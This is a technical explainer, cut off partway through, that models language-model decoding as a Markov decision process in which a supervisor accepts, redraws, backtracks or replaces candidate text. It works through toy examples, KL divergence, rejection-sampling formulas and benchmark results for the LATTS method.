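# Language-model sampling as a Markov decision process with supervisor interventions

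## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Given a piece of text, a large language model outputs the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. This procedure is called autoregressive sampling.

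The program doesn't have to keep everything it draws. A safety filter can reject a sentence and trigger another draw, and a checker can return a proof to the step before the error. These interventions change which texts come out, often in ways that are hard to guess. The Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty, is convenient for working out how the texts change. Four terms recur throughout. The *base sampler* is the frozen language model with its sampling settings, and it proposes the next piece of text. The *supervisor* is the program, second model or person that decides what happens to each proposal. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the text committed so far. A *candidate* is a token or longer piece that the base sampler has drawn but the supervisor has not yet committed.

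### From a prefix to the next token

For a prefix $s$, the network outputs one real number $z_v$ for every token $v$, known as its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to 1, so the network can output any real numbers as logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), so they depend only on the differences between logits.

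Picking a token is a separate operation. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, split it in two: the decoder first settles on a distribution over tokens, and then either draws from that distribution or takes its most probable token. Their example has three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. Here is what the common settings do to those scores:

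| Setting | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (plain softmax) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely.

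Truncation deletes some tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a fixed $k$ lets in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and cuts off reasonable options when it is flat. To avoid this, top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the table, token a alone reaches $p = 0.7$. Min-p, described in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (2025), sets its cutoff as a fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff here would be about 0.07, which would remove token c.

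These settings are part of the base sampler because they define what *BEAVER* (2025) calls the "effective distribution" of the text. A supervisor who redraws a thousand times from a top-k sampler will never see a token that top-k removed.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

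This is a proper distribution over finite responses only if generation stops with probability 1. Otherwise, the probabilities of finite responses sum to less than 1, and the remaining probability is on texts that never end. In practice, a maximum length ensures that generation stops.

Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, changing each token's distribution can have a surprising effect on whole responses. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.4 or Y with probability 0.6. X has only one possible ending, while Y has three equally likely ones. The response that starts with X then has probability 0.4, and each of the others has 0.2. Temperature 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales, which gives X a probability of 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Squaring the probabilities of the *whole responses* and rescaling gives 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57.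 Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely response less likely, even though a low temperature is supposed to be the cautious setting. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token's distribution and sharpening the distribution over whole responses produce different results, and a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs a two-token example with the same structure as this one. The same difference arises whenever a supervisor intervenes token by token.

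### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between *states* by taking *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The process also needs a distribution over starting states. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

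Han and Hu (2026) formulate text generation as a Markov decision process in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition deterministically appends that token to the prefix, and the end-of-sequence token leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished response receives $R(x, y)$.

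The reward comes late usually because the scoring function is meant for complete text. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summariser by scoring its output with a classifier that checks whether a document supports a summary. The classifier is meant for complete, grammatical sentences, so they gave zero reward to every token except the end-of-sequence token.

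Text generation trivially has the Markov property when the state is the full context. The next word can depend on a name forty pages back, but the state already contains those pages. There is also only one way to arrive at a given prefix, so knowing how the sampler got there adds nothing. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "the quick brown" to show why the state needs the full context. The token "brown" alone would not be enough, because it leaves out history that the next token depends on.

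The drawback of that triviality is that prefixes never merge. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so whatever a player learns about the position applies to all of them. Each prefix, however, has a single parent, the same text minus its last token, so the states form a tree with the prompt at the root. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) formalises this tree, with prefixes as nodes, tokens as edges and the probability of a response as the product of the weights along its path. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models, which means about $10^{45}$ possible prefixes ten tokens past the prompt. A supervisor can't keep a table of which ones are promising, so it has to generalise from prefixes it has seen, and will sometimes get that wrong.

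### The two-token sampler

A much smaller tree is enough for most of the arguments that follow. The *two-token sampler* writes responses of exactly two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 1/2 each. The second is good with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and is otherwise bad. A response earns reward 1 if its second token is good and 0 otherwise.

The four possible responses have these probabilities:

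| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.45 | 1 |
| A, bad | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, good | 0.05 | 1 |
| B, bad | 0.45 | 0 |

Without supervision the success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The first token earns nothing itself but mostly settles the outcome: once A is down the chance of success is 0.9, and once B is down it is 0.1. (Numbers of this kind are called prefix values, and controlled decoding relies on them.)

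### Who decides

So far the language model has been the agent. This *model-as-policy* reading is the usual one in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, where training adjusts a model's weights to raise its expected reward. Roit and colleagues note that the policy and the autoregressive language model are the same thing under their formulation, and recent work such as *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same set-up. Training sets the next-token probabilities, and all the randomness in a response comes from drawing tokens according to them, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. In the two-token sampler, fine-tuning would raise the probability of A above 1/2 and raise the probability of the good token after either first token, and the best policy would succeed every time.

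In the *supervisor-as-agent* reading the language model is frozen and belongs to the environment, like the weather in a farming problem. The supervisor picks an instruction, the base sampler draws a token under that instruction, and the prefix grows by whatever token came up. The transition is now random. If $u$ is the supervisor's action and $p_u$ the token distribution it produces, then

$$P(\text{next state} = s \text{ followed by } v \mid s, u) = p_u(v \mid s)$$

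| | Model as policy | Supervisor as agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prefix | The prefix, plus anything else the supervisor must track |
| Action | The next token | An instruction about the draw |
| Transition | Certain | Random, through the base sampler |
| What someone chooses | The next-token probabilities | The supervisor's rule |
| What is random | The draw from the policy | The base sampler's draw, and the supervisor's own if its rule is random |

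These readings differ in which probabilities someone is free to change. They correspond only loosely to training and deployment. *Collab* (2025), for example, steers generation at decoding time but still describes the language model as the policy that samples tokens.

In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a simple supervisor, a small network called a decoding adapter, to choose sampling settings for a language model they left unchanged. One version chooses a single setting for the whole response, which makes the problem a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one choice followed by a payoff. Another version chooses a temperature before every token, based on a compressed summary of the model's internal activations and the number of tokens left in the budget. These inputs don't capture the whole state, so Su and colleagues treat the problem as a *partially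 observable* Markov decision process. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the per-token adapter beat the best fixed setting by up to 10.2% under the same token budget. The per-response adapter gained 2–3% in a different comparison, which fixed the number of parallel samples.

The two-token sampler shows why choosing the temperature separately for each token can help. Any fixed temperature leaves the success rate at exactly 0.5, because lowering the temperature raises the chance of a good token after A by as much as it reduces it after B. A supervisor that can see the first token does better by decoding greedily after A, which makes the good token certain, and setting a very high temperature after B, which brings the chance of a good token close to 1/2. The success rate then approaches 0.75. Temperature alone cannot raise it further, since no temperature makes A more likely than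 B when the two start out equal. To exceed 0.75, the supervisor needs other actions, such as looking at a candidate after the draw and then accepting it, redrawing or backtracking.

### One sampler, several ways to cut it

Treating each token as one decision is a convention. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that ordinary sampling is equivalent to a process with two stages at each step. Write $q(\text{end})$ for the probability of the end-of-sequence token at some prefix. The sampler first stops with probability $q(\text{end})$ or continues with probability $1 - q(\text{end})$. If it continues, it draws an ordinary token $v$ with probability

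$$\frac{q(v)}{1 - q(\text{end})}$$

Multiplying the probabilities from the two stages gives $q(v)$. If the end token has probability 0.2 and two other tokens have 0.5 and 0.3, the sampler continues with probability 0.8 and then draws those two tokens with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The first token's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as its original probability.

A reader can't tell from the output which version produced it, but a supervisor can, because the two-stage version has a step where they can intervene on length alone. For example, halving the stopping probability to 0.1 makes continuation more likely but keeps the relative odds of the other tokens at 5 to 3.

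An action can also be larger than a single token. The two-token sampler can equally be treated as a single draw from the four responses in its table, and Chan and colleagues point out that much early work on fine-tuning treated the entire response as one action in this way. The distribution of the text is the same, but a supervisor that sees only finished responses cannot intervene after an unlucky B. Sentences and reasoning steps are intermediate sizes, and the choice of size is a design decision because it determines when the supervisor can intervene.

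### Measuring how far the text has moved

Every useful intervention changes the distribution of the text, and the usual measure of how much is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and an original distribution $Q$ it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over texts drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

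Suppose an intervention makes the two-token sampler start with A nine times out of ten and leaves the second token alone. For the first token, using natural logarithms,

$$D = 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. We can find the divergence without summing over all four responses again. By the chain rule, the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the prefixes that $P$ reaches. The second token's distribution hasn't changed after either A or B, so it adds zero and the total is still 0.368.

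The order of the arguments matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.511. If the intervention rules out B entirely, $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is $\log 2$, about 0.693, but the swapped version is infinite because the base sampler produces texts that the supervised one never does. For a supervisor that filters a base sampler's output, it makes sense to put the supervised distribution first.

Fine-tuning uses the same quantity, the KL divergence, to keep the model close to the original. Roit and colleagues added a term to each token's reward, the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the original model to its probability under the model in training. Averaged over the tokens that the new model draws, this term equals minus the KL divergence, so it lowers the average reward as the new model diverges from the original.

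## The supervisor's actions and what each does to the state

If the supervisor can reject a candidate and request another, the state must include more than the text so far.

### The supervised state

The state is $(x, y, c, m, b)$, where

- $x$ is the prompt,
- $y$ is the text committed so far,
- $c$ is the pending candidate,
- $m$ is the number of candidates drawn at this position, including $c$,
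- $b$ is the number of rejections left for the whole response.

At the start, $y$ is empty, the base sampler has drawn one candidate, $m$ is 1, and $b$ equals the full rejection budget. The supervisor then picks one of seven actions. In the table, $c^*$ is the highest-scoring candidate drawn at the current position and $r$ is a replacement from another source.

| Action | Committed text becomes | Attempts $m$ | Fresh random draw |
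|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $y$ followed by $c$ | 1 | Yes: the next candidate |
| Redraw | $y$, unchanged | $m + 1$ | Yes: another candidate at the same position |
| Take the best so far | $y$ followed by $c^*$ | 1 | Yes: the next candidate |
| Backtrack | $y$ minus its last piece or pieces | 1 | Yes: a candidate at the earlier position |
| Restart | Empty | 1 | Yes: a new first candidate |
| Replace | $y$ followed by $r$ | 1 | Yes: the next candidate, and often $r$ itself |
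| Stop | $y$, now final | – | No |

Every action except accept and stop rejects the pending candidate and so lowers $b$ by one. Once $b$ is zero, the supervisor can only accept or stop. If a committed piece ends the response, there are no more draws.

No single paper defines all of this. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) defines a decision process over text with a backspace action that deletes the last token. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Step Rejection, which trains a model to judge its own reasoning steps and includes both the attempt cap and the rejection budget. Other papers define different actions. For example, the controller in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) has three, called trust, fallback and expand.

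The last column of the table shows what the supervisor does not control. The supervisor can predict how accepting or backtracking will change the committed text, but not which candidate will come next. In Cundy and Ermon's process, appending and deleting are both deterministic because the language model is the agent. With a separate supervisor, deletion is still deterministic, but the next candidate is then drawn at random.

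A supervisor can also backtrack without a random draw. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) run a verifier after every token. When it rejects one, their program erases the last few tokens, including the rejected one, and replaces them greedily with the most likely tokens before it resumes sampling. They chose greedy replacement because they had found that unusual prefixes lead the model into mistakes, and it improved accuracy in their tests. If the program erases only one token and that token was the most likely one, the program puts the same token back without checking it again.

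A supervisor can replace the model's output in several ways. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a small model drafts each reasoning step and the program scores the draft. If the score is too low, a larger model writes the step instead, and the program commits that version without scoring it. A safety filter that swaps an answer for a fixed refusal also performs a replacement, but a deterministic one.

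Ordinary speculative decoding replaces single tokens and is designed to reproduce the larger model's distribution exactly. In the procedure that *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) describes, a small model with token probabilities $q$ proposes a token $v$, and the program accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ is the larger model's distribution. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(v) - q(v))$. Suppose the small model gives A and B probability 0.5 each, and the larger model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.4, and replaces every rejected B with A. It therefore outputs A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as the larger model.

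### Why the counters belong in the state

With a supervisor, the sampler can reach the same prefix in more than one way. It may have drawn A on the first try, or the supervisor may have rejected a B before the sampler drew A. If rejections are limited, the second history leaves one fewer, which affects what can happen next.

Suppose a supervisor may reject one candidate per response, and the two-token sampler has just proposed a bad second token after A. If A came up on the first draw, the supervisor still has its rejection, and a redraw gives a good token with probability 0.9. If it already used its rejection on a B, it has to commit the bad token and the response fails. The prompt, the committed text and the candidate are identical in both cases, yet the chance of success is 0.9 in one and 0 in the other. A state containing only those three things therefore breaks the Markov property, and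 adding $b$, the number of rejections left, restores it.

The same goes for the attempt count. With an attempt cap of 2 and no other limit on rejecting the first token, the success rate with B pending on the first attempt is still 0.5, because the supervisor can reject B and the redraw is equally likely to give A or B. If B is pending on the second attempt, the supervisor must commit it, so the rate is 0.1.

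If the supervisor can take the best candidate so far, the state must hold more than counters. Say the cap is 3, the supervisor accepts any score of at least 0.7, and the three candidates score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The supervisor then commits the second candidate, which it rejected earlier, so the state must still hold that candidate's text and score. Xiong and colleagues store every scored attempt at the current position for this. Storing only the best one so far would be enough, since a weaker candidate can never become the best later.

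Some supervisors use their memory of rejections to change the next draw. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, delete each rejected token from the vocabulary for the rest of that position. In the earlier example with tokens a, b and c at temperature 1, an ordinary redraw after rejecting a returns a again 70% of the time. With a deleted, the next draw is b with probability 0.88 and c with probability 0.12. The transition now depends on which tokens the supervisor has rejected, so the state must include those tokens rather than just a count of them. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, do the same with longer continuations, recording the forbidden ones in a trie (a tree with tokens along its branches) and subtracting their probability from all future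 draws.

Backtracking and restarting are another reason to keep a counter. A supervisor that can delete text may return to the same prefix repeatedly, so a length limit alone no longer guarantees that the process will end. That guarantee also requires a limit on rejections or deletions.

### Filtering, selecting and reweighting

Supervisors also differ in what they observe before acting. A *filter* looks at one candidate at a time and accepts or rejects it. A *selector* has the base sampler draw several candidates from the same prefix and commits one of them, usually the highest-scoring. For a selector, $c$ in the state is the list of candidates, and the action is the choice of one. A *reweighter* acts before the draw by reading the next-token probabilities and changing them, and the program then samples from the result. The most common example is token masking, which sets the probability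 of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest.

Lipkin and colleagues explain that, for a fixed list of forbidden tokens, filtering and masking produce the same distribution over the next token. If the permitted tokens have total probability $Z$, a filter needs $1/Z$ draws on average, while a mask may have to check the whole vocabulary, which in recent models often exceeds 100,000 tokens. The filter needs about 1.1 draws at $Z = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $Z = 0.001$, and for small enough $Z$ it does more checks than the mask. Deleting each rejected token before redrawing prevents this, because the supervisor can then reject each forbidden token at most once.

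The KL divergence of the filtered next-token distribution from the original is $-\log Z$, so the average number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. In the two-token sampler, ruling out B gives a divergence of $\log 2$ and takes two draws on average.

A selector always commits one of its candidates, even if they are all poor, and it generates all of them even when the first would have been good enough. However, it can generate them in parallel, and its verifier only needs to rank them correctly, whereas a filter with a threshold needs scores that are meaningful on an absolute scale.

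A reweighter needs the model's next-token probabilities, whereas a filter or selector can work with any service that returns text. Reweighting is also impractical for anything much longer than a token, because there are too many possible sentences to adjust the probability of each one. Supervisors that work on whole reasoning steps therefore mostly filter or select.

### Tokens, blocks and reasoning steps

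Checking small pieces saves tokens by catching errors early. Botta and colleagues prove how large the saving can be with a sampler that writes $D$ binary digits uniformly at random, where only the string of all zeros is acceptable. A supervisor that checks only finished strings needs $2^D$ strings on average, or $2^D D$ tokens. A supervisor that checks each digit and redraws the wrong ones needs two draws per digit on average, or $2D$ tokens. For 20 digits, checking finished strings takes about 21 million tokens, while checking each digit takes 40 tokens.

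The proof assumes a verifier that is always right about whether a prefix can still be completed acceptably. A trained verifier can only estimate this, and a fragment may contain little evidence, which is why Roit and colleagues scored only finished summaries. Longer blocks, such as a line of code or a step in a proof, are easier to judge, but the sampler may generate a lot of wasted text before the verifier checks it.

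The experiments don't establish a single best size for the pieces of text a supervisor judges. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, generate test cases for Python functions. Selecting among several candidates for each line helped, but checking every token and backtracking gave better accuracy for the same number of model calls. The two methods differ in both the size of the piece and the kind of supervisor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the size contributed.

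Xiong and colleagues tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on contest mathematics. They varied only the maximum step length and aimed for the same rejection rate at each length. Without a supervisor, the model scored 54.5%.

| Maximum tokens per step | Average steps per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63.3 | 54.7% |
| 512 | 31.7 | 54.4% |
| 1,024 | 15.8 | 64.6% |
| 2,048 | 8.8 | 64.6% |
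| 4,096 | 4.1 | 64.1% |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | 62.2% |

With steps of 512 tokens or fewer, the supervisor had essentially no benefit. This model writes very long solutions, so a few hundred tokens may be too few for the supervisor to judge usefully. The best step length is surely different for a model that solves problems in ten short lines, so these numbers are not a general guide.

### LATTS

LATTS, short for Locally Adaptive Test-Time Scaling, uses most of the actions in the table. Its designers, Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025), wanted to spend more computation on the hard steps of a solution and less on the easy ones. The base sampler writes one reasoning step at a time, with a blank line marking the end of each step. A verifier gives the step a score $r$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct or helpful. The acceptance test then has three parts:

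1. Draw a candidate step and score it.
2. Draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Accept the step if $u < f(r)$, and otherwise redraw from the same prefix.

The function $f$ sets how strict the test is. In the *tilted* version, $f(r) = r$, so a step that scores 0.9 passes nine times out of ten. In the *truncated* version, $f(r)$ is 1 when $r$ is at least a threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, so the random number doesn't affect the result. With unlimited attempts, accepted steps would follow the base sampler's distribution reweighted by $f(r)$.

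If the average acceptance probability at a prefix is $\alpha$, the expected number of attempts is $1/\alpha$. Harder steps therefore get more attempts automatically, and the system doesn't have to estimate their difficulty in advance. Uscidda and colleagues define the *local difficulty* of a step as $1 - \alpha$.

LATTS allows at most 32 attempts per step. At $\alpha = 0.25$, all 32 fail about once in 10,000 times. At $\alpha = 0.02$ they fail more than half the time, and the system needs a fallback. There are four to choose from:

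- *Stop* ends the attempt and returns a default answer such as "I don't know".
- *Max* commits the highest-scoring of the rejected candidates.
- *Backtrack* deletes the previous step and draws new candidates for it.
- *Restart* deletes the whole solution and begins again.

The operator picks one fallback before the run, and LATTS uses it at most eight times. This limit replaces a rejection budget, so the state holds a count of fallbacks instead of $b$. The published pseudocode mistakenly resets this count to zero on every pass through the main loop, so the limit would never take effect. Its final "stop" branch also wrongly applies to steps that the test has just accepted, so a program that followed it literally would end after its first accepted step. The text and recorded runs show what Uscidda and colleagues intended.

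One of those runs is on a problem from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The task is to find $f(-2) + f(-1) + f(0)$ for $f(x) = (3x-2)/(x-2)$. The run uses the truncated version with a threshold of 0.5.

| Step | Attempt | Candidate, abridged | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $f(-2) = 2$ | 1.000 | Accept |
| 2 | 1 | $f(-1) = 5/3$ | 1.000 | Accept |
| 3 | 1 | $f(0) = 1$ | 1.000 | Accept |
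| 4 | 1 | The sum is $2 + 5/3 + 1$ | 0.996 | Accept |
| 5 | 1 | $2 = 6/3$ | 0.965 | Accept |
| 6 | 1 | $6/3 + 5/3 + 1 = 12/3$ | 0.113 | Redraw |
| 6 | 2 | The same sum, simplified to 4 | 0.061 | Redraw |
| 6 | 3 | $6/3 + 5/3 + 3/3 = 14/3$ | 0.945 | Accept |
| 7 | 1 | The final answer | 1.000 | Accept |

The base sampler made the same arithmetic mistake twice at step 6 before it got the sum right, so the seven steps took nine candidates.

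Given the same candidates and scores, the tilted test would have accepted one of the two wrong sums about 17% of the time. A threshold of 0.99 would have rejected both, but it would also have rejected step 5 and the correct version of step 6. If all 32 attempts at step 6 had failed, backtracking would have deleted step 5 even though it contains no error, because LATTS always removes the most recent step.

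### How well LATTS works

Uscidda and colleagues used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as base samplers and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model as the verifier. They used more computation by generating up to 32 solutions per problem and taking a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. The strongest competing method was beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and repeatedly drops the low-scoring ones.

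On MATH500 with the 1-billion-parameter model, tilted LATTS beat beam search by about 15% with a limit of 100,000 generated tokens per problem. It also reached 50% accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens. With 32 solutions per problem, the small model matched a single unaided answer from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

That last comparison favors the small model because the token counts include rejected candidates but leave out the verifier, which is seven times the size of the model it supervises. The omission matters less in the comparison with beam search, which needed about 80 verifier calls per problem, against about 20 for LATTS with a threshold of 0.99. Uscidda and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as the verifier, asking it whether each step was correct. Accuracy fell slightly, but LATTS still outperformed the other methods.

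The best threshold depended on how many solutions Uscidda and colleagues generated. For a single solution, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 steadily improved accuracy on MATH500 but required more redraws. With many solutions to vote over, lower thresholds were more accurate, apparently because voting benefits from variety and can outweigh the occasional bad solution. On AIME, a set of 90 much harder competition problems, 0.99 was best at every budget. They suggest that on hard problems a small error in one step is enough to ruin the answer.

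The LATTS paper compares the four fallbacks on MATH500 with single solutions and the 0.99 threshold, which often exhausts the 32 attempts. Backtracking was more accurate than restarting and used less compute, as one might expect, since a restart discards every step that had already passed. Stop and max used less compute than either but were less accurate. In a parallel version of LATTS, the base sampler draws candidates in batches, and if any candidate in a batch passes, the system commits the highest-scoring one. With a batch of 32 and max as the fallback, the system commits the highest-scoring candidate whether or not any passes, so the filter becomes a selector. Batches save time but change which text comes out, since the original version commits the first candidate that passes rather than the best.

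The gains have not carried over well to newer models. Xiong and colleagues ran LATTS as a baseline on three reasoning models and five sets of contest problems, with one solution per problem:

| Base sampler | Without a supervisor | LATTS | Tokens relative to no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 56.2% | 1.14 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 24.8% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 56.3% | 1.11 |

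Two of the three models did slightly worse with LATTS than without it in tests by Xiong and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method and didn't test the weighted vote that produced the largest gains in the original experiments. The verifier is a likely cause of the drop. In the same tests, using a process reward model to choose among eight complete solutions raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy only from 54.5% to 54.6%, while a majority vote over eight solutions reached 62.4%.

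## How accepting and rejecting change what the model writes

When the supervisor can only accept or redraw, a short formula gives the distribution of the committed text. Suppose the base sampler draws candidate $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and the supervisor accepts it with probability $a(c)$. The function $a$ is the *acceptance rule*, and its average over draws is

$$Z = \sum_c p(c)\,a(c)$$

For $c$ to be the text committed on attempt $k$, the supervisor must reject $k-1$ candidates, which has probability $(1-Z)^{k-1}$. The base sampler must then draw $c$ and the supervisor must accept it, which has probability $p(c)\,a(c)$. Adding over all attempts gives

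$$P(\text{commit } c) = p(c)\,a(c)\sum_{k \ge 1}(1-Z)^{k-1} = \frac{p(c)\,a(c)}{Z}$$

The committed text therefore follows the base sampler's distribution multiplied by the acceptance rule and rescaled to sum to 1. The average number of attempts is $1/Z$. Filtering out forbidden tokens is the special case where $a$ is always 0 or 1.

If the supervisor accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 for the first token of the two-token sampler, the overall acceptance probability is $Z = 0.5$. The accepted token is then A with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and getting an accepted token takes two attempts on average. Halving both acceptance probabilities would leave A's probability at 0.9 but double the average number of attempts.

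Rejection can raise a candidate's probability by at most a factor of $1/Z$, because $a(c)$ in the formula is at most 1. For example, a supervisor that accepts half of the candidates it sees can at most double the probability of any one of them.

### Aiming for a chosen distribution

The same result works in reverse. Let $q$ be a *target distribution*, the one that the supervised sampler is meant to produce, and let $C$ be the largest value of $q(c)/p(c)$. The supervisor can reach $q$ exactly with the rule

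$$a(c) = \frac{q(c)}{C\,p(c)}$$

This takes $C$ attempts on average. No other rule of this kind is faster, because of the limit on how much rejection can raise a probability.

For a target of 90% A, the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. The fastest rule always accepts A and accepts B one time in nine. It takes 1.8 attempts on average, slightly fewer than the two in the example above.

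Usually the supervisor can compute a weight for each candidate but not the average weight, which it needs to calculate these acceptance probabilities. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that estimates the average first. The operator picks a tolerated error $\delta$ and a number $M$ that is at least $4C$. The program draws $N = 4M\log(4/\delta)$ candidates to estimate the average weight, then makes up to $N$ attempts at ordinary rejection. If they all fail, it commits a fresh draw unchecked. The output distribution is within $\delta$ of the target in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

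This guarantee takes many draws even in easy cases. With $C = 1.8$, $M = 7.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the program makes 173 draws for the estimate and then about seven more to get an acceptance. The number of draws grows only in proportion to $M$, though, and tightening $\delta$ adds few.

### The reward behind an acceptance rule

Fine-tuning with a reward $R$ and a KL penalty of weight 1 maximises

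$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}[R(c)] - D(q \,\|\, p)$$

If $S = \sum_c p(c)e^{R(c)}$ and $q^*(c) = p(c)e^{R(c)}/S$, then this expression equals $\log S - D(q \,\|\, q^*)$. Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = q^*$, so the best distribution is proportional to $p(c)e^{R(c)}$.

If a supervisor accepts $c$ with probability $a(c)$ and resamples after each rejection, the accepted outputs follow the distribution $p(c)\,a(c)/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that an attempt is accepted. Ideal fine-tuning with reward $\log a(c)$ and a KL penalty of weight 1 toward the original model would produce the same distribution. The maximum of that fine-tuning objective is $\log Z$, so a lower maximum means the supervisor needs more attempts on average, since the expected number is $1/Z$.

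The LATTS paper gets this correspondence wrong. Uscidda and colleagues state that their target, the base distribution times the acceptance probability $f(r)$, maximises the average of $f(r)$ minus the KL divergence. By the derivation above, that objective gives $p \cdot e^{f(r)}$ instead. Suppose two reasoning steps are equally likely and the tilted test accepts them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. LATTS commits the better step 90% of the time, but their objective would give it only 69%. The gap is worse for the truncated test, where the objective would give a step that always fails $1/e$ times the weight of one that always passes. Replacing $f(r)$ with $\log f(r)$ fixes the equation. The experiments are unaffected because the sampling procedure doesn't use the equation.

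### Whole responses and single tokens

When a response has several positions, what the model writes depends heavily on where the supervisor applies its test. Suppose the goal is to get only responses that end in a good token. We can compare three ways of doing this with the two-token sampler.

1. It draws both tokens, and if the second is bad, it throws away the whole response and starts again.
2. It commits the first token unchecked and redraws the second until it is good.
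3. It accepts the first token with probability equal to its chance of success, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. It then redraws the second token until it is good.

| What the supervisor checks | Responses starting with A | Average tokens drawn | KL divergence from the base sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole response | 90% | 4 | 0.693 |
| The second token only | 50% | 6.56 | 1.204 |
| The first token by its chance of success, then the second | 90% | 4 | 0.693 |

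All three methods always succeed. Each try at whole-response rejection succeeds half the time and uses two tokens, so the method uses 4 tokens on average. It keeps the relative odds of the good responses at 0.45 to 0.05.

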